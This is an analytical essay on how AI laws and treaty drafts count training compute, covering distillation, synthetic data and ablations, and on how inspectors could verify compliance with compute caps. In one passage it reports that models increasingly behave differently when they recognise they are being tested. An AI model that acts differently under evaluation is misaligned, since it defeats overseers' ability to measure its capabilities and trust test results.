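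Suppose a company pre-trains a teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 10^24 FLOP to distil it into a student. The student is far below the threshold if it counts as a new model, because the teacher's training is then excluded, but already above it if it counts as a later stage of the teacher's lifecycle. The result may depend on how the company made the student. A student that starts from a cut-down copy of the teacher's weights is clearly downstream of the teacher's pre-training, whereas one with its own large pre-training run could be a new model. The guidelines don't make clear whether it is.

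According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, it can use a fixed threshold instead. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the fixed thresholds as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

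Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers rarely comes near these limits. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 0.004% of the original training compute, roughly 1/8,000 of the one-third limit. A company can therefore add much of a teacher's reasoning ability to a model without becoming its provider.

The Commission also doesn't limit the exemption for public data to data published by others, so a developer could generate trillions of tokens, publish them and then train on them without counting the compute used to generate them. Competitors could then use the same data, but a company close to the threshold might accept that.

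### Rules in the United States

SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It has no detailed rules like the Commission's, so it is unclear whether running a model to generate training data counts as training. A developer whose total exceeds 10^26 FLOP only when synthetic data generation is included could reasonably argue either way.

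The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counts as one if its own compute cost more than $5 million. At the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, $5 million buys roughly 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 25 to 100 times less than the 10^26 operations required for other models.

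This approach avoids dividing a teacher's compute among its students, since the regulator only has to know whether the teacher was a frontier model. But it would not cover a student of DeepSeek-R1, because R1 took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also not cover a model distilled from a frontier teacher for less than $5 million. The rule also depends on identifying the teacher, and the tests that do this from weights are unreliable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the June text is not the final one.

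In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its AI diffusion rule, which would have restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### Treaty drafts

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. The definition covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate, and a search trains a model with each of many values. A thousand trials of 2 × 10^21 FLOP each would total 2 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the limit if the whole search counts as one run, though each trial alone would be below even the monitoring threshold.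 The draft has no minimum size for a search to count as large-scale.

Ordinary ablations would mostly go uncounted. Even Hugging Face's tests on the full-size SmolLM3 took only about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP each, below the reporting threshold of 10^22, so the company could have run any number of them without reporting any, unless the coalition treated them as a single search. Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts such work in another way, by banning or controlling research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it.

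The thresholds are justified partly by what small groups of chips can do. The draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The upper limit was also set slightly below the compute of leading models in August 2025, as a buffer against more efficient training methods.

The draft agreement bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. According to its notes, the limit is meant for models that already existed when the agreement took effect, since nobody can recall weights that are already public. But the article itself applies to new models too, so a developer who pre-trained one with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and then used 1.5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning would break it, although the total is below 10^24. The draft also has no rule for adding up smaller runs, so a developer could post-train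 an old model five times with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, as long as inspectors approved every run.

The draft also relies on approval to deal with teachers and synthetic data, and doesn't count the compute used for either towards a student's total. A new teacher trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would itself be illegal. But Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025, and the coalition would let people keep running existing models. A developer could distil one of them into a new model while staying below the limit.

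For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to submit all the training code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition could leave "data generation" off that list, which would let inspectors forbid training a student model on a powerful teacher's answers. Smaller runs would not have to be reported, and the distillation of Llama 3.1 8B took only about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the monitoring threshold. The coalition therefore could not stop this kind of distillation by monitoring training runs, even if it wanted to.

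The draft by Scher and colleagues also counts operations differently from the Commission, which counts each one equally, whatever its precision. The draft uses the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't lower the count by switching to 8-bit numbers, and a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two.

Aguirre's definition of training compute is the broadest of these. It includes every computation that could have changed a model's output, such as training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If another model produced some of the training data, that model's training counts as well. Counting stops where a person significantly changed what was passed on. The definition therefore includes teacher models and synthetic data, but probably not ablations, because their results reach the model through the developers'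 choices. Of the definitions in the table, Aguirre's is the closest to lineage compute.

Two other proposals, not in the table, set strict limits of 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) and 10^27 FLOP (Miotti and colleagues). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, including these two, and deliberately leave open how high the threshold should be. Across all the proposals, the strict limits differ by a factor of 1,000, far more than the usual difference between final-run and total development compute. Whether a limit counts the final run or total development compute matters most for models near that limit.

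### Should everything count?

Casper and colleagues want a full count of development compute because they expect developers to move work into whatever category a rule leaves out. Developers would have a reason to train a teacher model and distil it if only the last stage of training counted, or to train many models and release the best if unsuccessful versions were ignored.

They would let developers leave out of the count any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data, since counting it would discourage safety work. Developers could also leave out open models and datasets released by others, because anyone can use those and the compute used to make them is often unknown. A developer's own recent releases, for example those from the six months before development began, would still count, so that developers couldn't exclude compute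 by releasing their work first.

That loophole would not close completely, because a developer could publish a teacher model and wait six months, or two companies without a formal partnership could each publish part of the work. Casper and colleagues recognise that the phrase "only to reduce risks" will also be disputed, since many safety techniques make a model more useful too. They would therefore require developers to submit an itemised report that auditors could check, justifying every exemption and estimate.

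The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, took a much narrower view in a 2024 issue brief. According to Casper and colleagues, it would count only the end-to-end training of the model, excluding discarded branches and the recalculation of results that the chips could have stored. It would also let developers adapt the calculation to the circumstances.

A narrow count has advantages. If a threshold is a proxy for what the model can do, a discarded branch shouldn't count because it adds nothing to the model's capabilities. Recalculation saves memory without changing the model, so counting it would give identical models different totals. The final run also has a clear beginning and end, whereas several models often share the same experiments. The Commission accepted much of this reasoning when it excluded recalculation and exploratory research.

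Casper and colleagues object that discarded work often helps a developer reach a capability. This is most convincing when a developer makes several versions and keeps the best, because finding the best one depends on having the others to compare it with. It is weaker for an ablation that only confirms a published result, because the developer could have skipped it and ended up with the same model.

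Which compute a rule should count depends largely on the rule's purpose. A regulator deciding which models need safety testing cares about capability. Lineage compute is a better measure of that than either final-run or total compute, because a teacher model's training helps explain what its student can do and a failed run doesn't. The case for counting experiments is stronger in a treaty meant to slow AI development, since developers find better methods through experiments.

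Changing which compute counts also changes how strict a threshold is. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP after estimating the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and were based only on parameters and tokens, or on the chip-hours of training. If developers had to count all development compute, the same threshold would cover much smaller models. If FLOP divide up as spending did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, a cap of 10^24 FLOP on total development compute would allow final runs of only about 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

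Two models with equal FLOP totals can also have very different abilities, whichever FLOP a regulator includes and even when both developers count honestly. Epoch AI points out that some stages of training improve a model far more than others for the same compute. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which it believes was built on GPT-4o with additional training that probably took less than 10% as much compute as the pre-training. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also generates more reasoning before it answers. The same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

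### Rules for companies instead of models

A regulator can avoid many of these disputes by applying rules to companies instead of individual models. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one way around the problem of defining compute, and Casper and colleagues mention developers or families of models as possible alternatives to single models. The threshold could be based on a company's yearly spending on research compute, so nobody would have to decide how to divide the compute for ablations and teacher models among models.

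Some laws already test a developer's revenue or spending. California's SB 53 imposes its strictest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, but the agreed amendments replaced this with a revenue test like California's. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of research, since a well-funded start-up could train a very large model before it sells anything.

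Research spending would be a better measure, but the companies covered would depend on the threshold. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, but not Z.ai or MiniMax in the years that Denain and Wu examined. A threshold of $100 million a year would have covered all four.

Regulators would still need accounting rules, for example for chips a company owns and costs it spreads over several years. A company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers could also shift reported spending between the two, much as a developer can shift compute between a final run and other development work.

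A trigger based on spending also can't replace a cap on training, because a company can train a capable model on a small budget by distilling from other models, and a large budget may go to thousands of small experiments. To cap research, regulators would have to limit how many chips a company uses for it or how many hours it uses them. That would cover ablations, failed runs and private teacher models without anyone having to assign their compute to a particular model, but it would require access to the company's data centres.

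## What can weight analysis establish about compliance with a compute cap?

Weight analysis can sometimes prove that a developer broke a compute cap, but it can never prove that a developer complied. At best, it gives a lower bound on the compute of the final run. That compute counts towards all three kinds of cap considered here (on a single training run, on lineage compute and on total development compute), so a bound above any of these caps proves that the developer broke it. If the bound is below the cap, the analyst has learned nothing about compliance, because the true figure could be far higher.

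Even a lower bound above the cap doesn't show a violation unless the accused developer used that compute while the cap was in force. The treaty draft by researchers at MIRI would let people go on using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A company that lightly fine-tunes one of them releases weights that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, even though its own training stayed under the limit. Before accusing anyone, an inspector would have to rule out that the weights came from one of these models.

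The invented student model from the discussion of distillation shows how little we can learn from a bound. Suppose one developer made both the student and its teacher while a cap of 10^24 FLOP was in force, and released only the student. The student's final run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher took 4 × 10^24 to train and another 2 × 10^23 to write part of the student's training text, so the whole lineage took 4.68 × 10^24.

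| Cap of 10^24 FLOP on | Compute that counts | Does the developer comply? | Best possible finding from the student's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single training run | 4.8 × 10^23 for the student and 4 × 10^24 for the teacher, separately | No, because of the teacher | At least 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Lineage compute | 4.68 × 10^24 | No | At least 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Total development compute | 4.68 × 10^24 plus all experiments | No | At least 4.8 × 10^23 |

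The developer uses at least four times the compute that any version of the cap allows. But even an inspector who estimated the compute of the student's final run exactly would get less than half the limit.

### A cap on a single run

The lower bound depends on how efficiently the inspector thinks a developer could have trained. Suppose the inspector calibrates against today's models and assumes that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a certain factor each year. If the developer's methods improved at a different rate, the result is off by

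bound = actual compute × (actual yearly gain / assumed yearly gain)^years

If the inspector assumes a gain of 3× a year and the developer achieved 16×, the bound is about 28 times too high after two years, and the inspector would accuse a developer who had used only 4 × 10^22 FLOP of breaking a cap of 10^24. If the inspector cautiously assumes 60× and the developer achieved 16×, the bound is 14 times too low over the same period, and a developer could use 10^25 FLOP without the bound reaching the cap. No single assumed gain avoids both errors, because developers differ in how efficiently they train and some keep their methods secret.

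False accusations can outnumber true ones even if a test is fairly good. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 models, 20 of which broke the cap. A test that catches 80% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other models would flag 16 models that broke the cap and 49 that didn't, so about a quarter of the accusations would be correct.

How much doubt to accept about compliance is a political decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares AI limits with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

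The parties to a compute cap would have to agree in advance on how to respond to an ambiguous finding. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary pause of the chips. A bound on compute inferred from the weights would justify the first step, and perhaps the second.

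### A cap on lineage compute

The inspector can prove a breach of a lineage cap by adding the teacher's training compute to the lower bound on the student's final run, provided the teacher is identifiable and its compute is public. For example, the pre-training of DeepSeek-R1's base model alone adds at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to the lineage of any R1 student. If the cap counts all of a teacher's training, that is more than three times the limit, and the inspector does not have to assume anything about how efficiently the student learned.

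The accusation then depends on identifying the teacher correctly. When the real teacher was missing from the candidates, the distillation test by Rawat and colleagues sometimes named a wrong one. If the test names a very large model when the real teacher was small, the inspector accuses a developer who complied. With the invented student, the inspector misses the breach because nobody outside the company can query its private teacher, so there is no candidate to test.

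Distillation can also lead an inspector to overestimate the compute of the student's own run. In the pre-training experiments described earlier, a student with a teacher did as well as an ordinary model trained with 1.3 to 2 times the compute. An inspector who didn't know about the teacher could therefore put the student's final run at 6.2 × 10^23 to 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10^23. Under a single-run cap of 10^24, the highest of these estimates would put a compliant run just short of an apparent violation. Under a lineage cap, even that estimate is only a fifth of the lineage's true compute.

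Whether the student exceeds the cap can depend on how the rule divides the teacher's compute. If the rule divides it by use and assigns the student only 1%, the student complies because its total is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

### A cap on total development compute

Here the final run is still the only valid lower bound. An inspector could multiply it by the ratio of total to final-run spending, which ranged from 4.4 to 10.4 at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. For the invented student, this gives 2.1 × 10^24 to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the cap. The inspector would conclude that the cap was exceeded, which happens to be correct.

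The same calculation would wrongly put other developers over the cap. SmolLM3's final run took about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's ratio gives an estimated total of 2.1 × 10^24, twice the cap, while MiniMax's ratio gives 8.8 × 10^23, which is within it. Hugging Face's own records suggest a total of about 3.2 × 10^23, excluding post-training trials, if the experiments used chips as efficiently as the main run. The multiplier can also miss a breach. If a developer used 10^23 FLOP on its final run and 5 × 10^24 on experiments, it would have used five times the limit, but MiniMax's ratio would give an estimated total of only 4.4 × 10^23.

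### Does the unseen compute matter?

One view is that it matters little if weight analysis misses the compute spent on teacher models and ablations, because a compute cap is only a proxy for a limit on capability. On this view, whatever the teachers and ablations contributed is already present in the released model, so regulators should test the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chose a training threshold as an example partly because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk. They would prefer rules requiring developers to show that a system is safe, but the field doesn't yet understand safety well enough to write them.

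Capability tests also catch cases in which compute is a poor proxy for capability. Daley points out that, with better algorithms, a run that complies with the cap can produce exactly the model the cap was meant to prevent. A model can also become more capable without further training by reasoning for longer before it answers.

The main objection is that tests don't show the most a model can do. According to Scher, nobody can yet establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, and models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test. He concludes that test results can only show that an investigation is warranted. Baker and colleagues note that testing public products also misses models that a company uses only internally. Testing also comes late, because once a developer has released the weights, anyone can copy them. Daley points out that a regime that detects a forbidden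 run at that stage provides information but comes too late to give a warning.

Supporters of testing can reply that compute estimates from released weights come just as late and are even less precise. Regulators can also test earlier. Baker and colleagues propose evaluations at regular intervals during training, and the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic in which hardware security features kept the model and the test questions confidential.

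The other view is that outside compute matters because it makes later models stronger. Experiments produce better methods, and a private teacher model can train any number of students, so testing the first student doesn't show what the next one will be able to do. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would fit under a cap of 10^24 in about two years. At 16× a year, it would take ten months. The MIRI draft therefore combines its cap with restrictions on research. Scher argues that a treaty limiting only compute would leave AI progress to continue through algorithms and data. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any fixed limit on compute can hold indefinitely. They mention rules on compute-intensive experiments as one way to gain time, though with significant drawbacks.

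The best argument against capping total development compute is that counting FLOP is a poor way to control research. About half of the pre-training innovations that Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s or about 10^21 FLOP. Such a cap would restrict large routine experiments while hardly affecting many of the small ones that produce new ideas. Restricting the research itself also has drawbacks. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and leaves open which research a treaty should ban.

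Some methods show their full value only at scale, so large runs still matter to this dispute. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored chips for relevant methods that were unknown when the agreement began. This would limit the use of new ideas even if nobody had noticed the experiments behind them.

Direct testing is better evidence than any compute estimate for a rule about whether a particular model is safe to release, and the unseen compute matters mainly as an explanation of the results. Unseen compute matters a great deal for a cap meant to hold for years, because it helps determine how capable the next model under the cap will be. Research restrictions, if they worked, would also make weight analysis more reliable, since slower algorithmic progress would keep the inspector's calibration accurate for longer. Scher guesses that banning such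 research would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative.

### Other evidence

Inspectors who need to know about compute used outside the final run must use evidence other than the weights. The methods below apply to different caps, and some could be used much sooner than others.

| Evidence | Single-run cap | Lineage cap | Cap on total development compute | Readiness |
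| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-use accounting | Can rule out a breach on known chips | Only if the records link each teacher to its students | Can give the total on known chips | Inspections possible now, sensors and analysis need research |
| Rerunning parts of training | Can confirm a declared run | Can confirm each declared run in the lineage | Only the declared runs | Heuristic methods exist, with known weaknesses |
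| Zero-knowledge proofs | Could prove that a declared run stayed below the cap | Would need a proof for every model in the lineage | Only the declared runs | About three years from a proof of concept |
| Financial records | Too coarse for 10^24 FLOP | No | Rough total for a company | Available now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Can report a breach | Can report a private teacher | Can report large experiments | Available now, effectiveness unclear |

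### Accounting for the chips

Chip-use accounting adds up all the work a data centre's chips did. The developer declares its workloads, inspectors check the declarations, and the developer shows that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This is the most promising evidence for a cap on total development compute, because ablations, failed runs and private teacher models all use chips.

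Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared workloads took place as described, that those workloads comply with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. The whole system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

At the utilisation of about 35% that DeepSeek-V3 achieved in pre-training, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a single run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 800,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 4,096 H100s has 8.8 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so inspectors could rule out such a run only if the records accounted for more than 91% of them.

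Sensors could help check the records. Baker and colleagues describe devices that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, from which inspectors could estimate how many operations the chips performed. They could then look for chips that used more power than the declared work needed, or for declared work that seemed unnecessarily slow. Such estimates are imprecise because they are based on measurements taken outside the chip. In the example, a 10% error would be larger than the whole forbidden run.

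Two other kinds of equipment would give more detail. Network taps record some of the data that chips exchange, and security features built into the chips could log which code and data the chips used. The built-in features would allow the smallest errors but are the hardest to trust, because researchers have repeatedly broken such protections and one side in a treaty may have made the chips. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain vulnerable until they have been substantially researched and tested.

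The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is also low for these methods. Baker and colleagues designed their system for runs that use thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a run at the cap is smaller than the activity the system is meant to detect. Inspectors would need to take more precise measurements or monitor smaller groups of chips.

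Some measures limit what chips can do, which leaves less to measure. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. They could then serve a model to users but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology, together with physical access for inspectors, would probably be enough. But the restriction wouldn't prevent training that fits on 128 chips, and most of the verification methods they review still need years of research.

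### Rerunning and proving a training run

A developer could also prove how it trained a particular model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that developers keep a record of each training run, including the settings, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints of the weights. At random times, software on the chips would also save a copy of the part of the model in their memory, and inspectors would later check these copies against the record.

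Rerunning the whole training would take as much compute as the original. The inspectors would therefore pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+k), which are k training steps apart. They would start from W_i, train on the recorded data and compare their result, W′_(i+k), with the recorded checkpoint:

‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance ε allows for small differences in how chips round numbers. The work would run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, to keep the developer's data and weights secret.

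Inspectors would also have to examine enough physical chips to find one that took part in a forbidden run. Under Shavit's formula and assumptions, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a stock of 100,000 H100s would require about 7,600 chip inspections a year. This would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, but only if the run used at least twice the threshold. For ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, about 2.3 million inspections a year would be needed. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year per inspector, that would take about 2,300 inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Shavit estimated that an organisation of about the agency's size would be enough for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

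The method isn't ready for use between rival states. Later researchers defeated the original checkpoint test, and no one has yet proved any version secure. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to verify, because the model generates much of its training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. A correct record for one model also doesn't show that the company trained no others, so the method depends on chip-use accounting as well.

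A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that would let the developer show that a computation took place as claimed without revealing its data or weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) outlines a system for large training runs. The developer would publish digital fingerprints of the initial weights, data and design before training, and of intermediate results during it. Devices on the network between the machines would record independent fingerprints of the traffic. An auditor could then pick steps at random and demand proof that the declared procedure produced both the intermediate results and the traffic.

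The system could also prove that the running total of compute stayed below a threshold. It is the only method described here that could give strong evidence that a particular run complied with a cap, instead of just failing to find a breach. Like reruns, it would provide no evidence about runs the developer hadn't declared.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a usable proof of concept is about 36 months away and would add 2–10% to the cost of a training run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Baker and colleagues report an earlier estimate that put the overhead of such proofs at about 500,000 times. Most of the 2–10% comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time, which slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Nobody has tested the complete system at full scale, and thirteen technical problems remain open.

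The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, and training spread over several data centres. It therefore doesn't currently cover many of the models that would most concern a treaty.

### Money and people

Financial records can show that a company spent a lot on compute, but they are weak evidence about single runs near the cap. At the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.2 million to $5.6 million. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, so such a run would be 1% to 4% of that spending and hard to pick out of the accounts. The accounts are stronger evidence of total compute. At the same prices and utilisation, $141 million would buy 25 to 120 times 10^24 FLOP, so the company clearly used more than 10^24 FLOP on research in total,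 even if its experiments used chips much less efficiently. Baker and colleagues regard financial audits as a supplement to other checks, since documents can be false.

People who work on a model can report facts that its weights and accounts don't reveal, such as the existence of a private teacher. Large models have many contributors. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Protected channels for whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them the easiest methods to introduce quickly. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Fewer people will know about a breach if AI systems take over more of the research.

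Scher suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes full-time auditors inside the leading companies, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

None of these methods reliably finds the smallest experiments. The designs by Shavit and by Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing, partly because monitoring it would intrude on ordinary users. Scher calls computing on the scale of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could find all such clusters. A whistleblower might report one, but verification cannot rule out small violations of a strict cap on total development compute. A workable cap would therefore have to exempt or tolerate small experiments.

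### Checking a declared record against the weights

Released weights are more useful once the developer has handed over a training record, because the analyst can check whether the declared history fits the weights instead of having to work out the history from the weights alone. Daley describes a problem in which monitoring exposes secrets, the monitored side restricts access, and the remaining doubt leads to demands for more monitoring. This check avoids that problem because examining weights that anyone can already download exposes no further secrets.

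Some checks are exact. The last checkpoint in the record should match the released file, apart from any conversion to another number format. If it doesn't, some training is missing from the record or the record belongs to another model. The declared pre-training compute should be roughly 6 times the number of active parameters in the file times the declared number of training tokens. Inspectors could also rerun the last recorded segment of training and compare the result with the released model. The released weights would then serve as one of Shavit's snapshots, taken at the end of the run.

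Other checks are statistical. With access to the developer's test text and tokenizer, an inspector can measure the model's loss under the same conditions as the developer did and compare it with the logged figure. This removes one of the biggest sources of error in inferring the number of tokens, but it still can't detect small discrepancies. Under the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a record that listed a tenth of SmolLM3's 11 trillion tokens would imply a loss about 2% higher than the real one, which an inspector might notice. A record that listed half of them would imply a loss only about 0.5% higher. SmolLM3's chip-hours wouldn't reveal a twofold understatement either, since they are consistent with 11 trillion tokens at 20% utilisation and with twice as many at 40%. Rerunning segments and checking the recorded data would be better evidence.

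Inspectors could also use a record to find a teacher that they couldn't identify from the weights. The invented student's record would include a trillion tokens of machine-written text, and inspectors could ask which model wrote them and demand that model's record too. Scher suggests running AI-text detectors on training data where a treaty limits synthetic data, and the same tools might reveal generated text that the developer hadn't declared. If inspectors found the private teacher, its record would show a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap.
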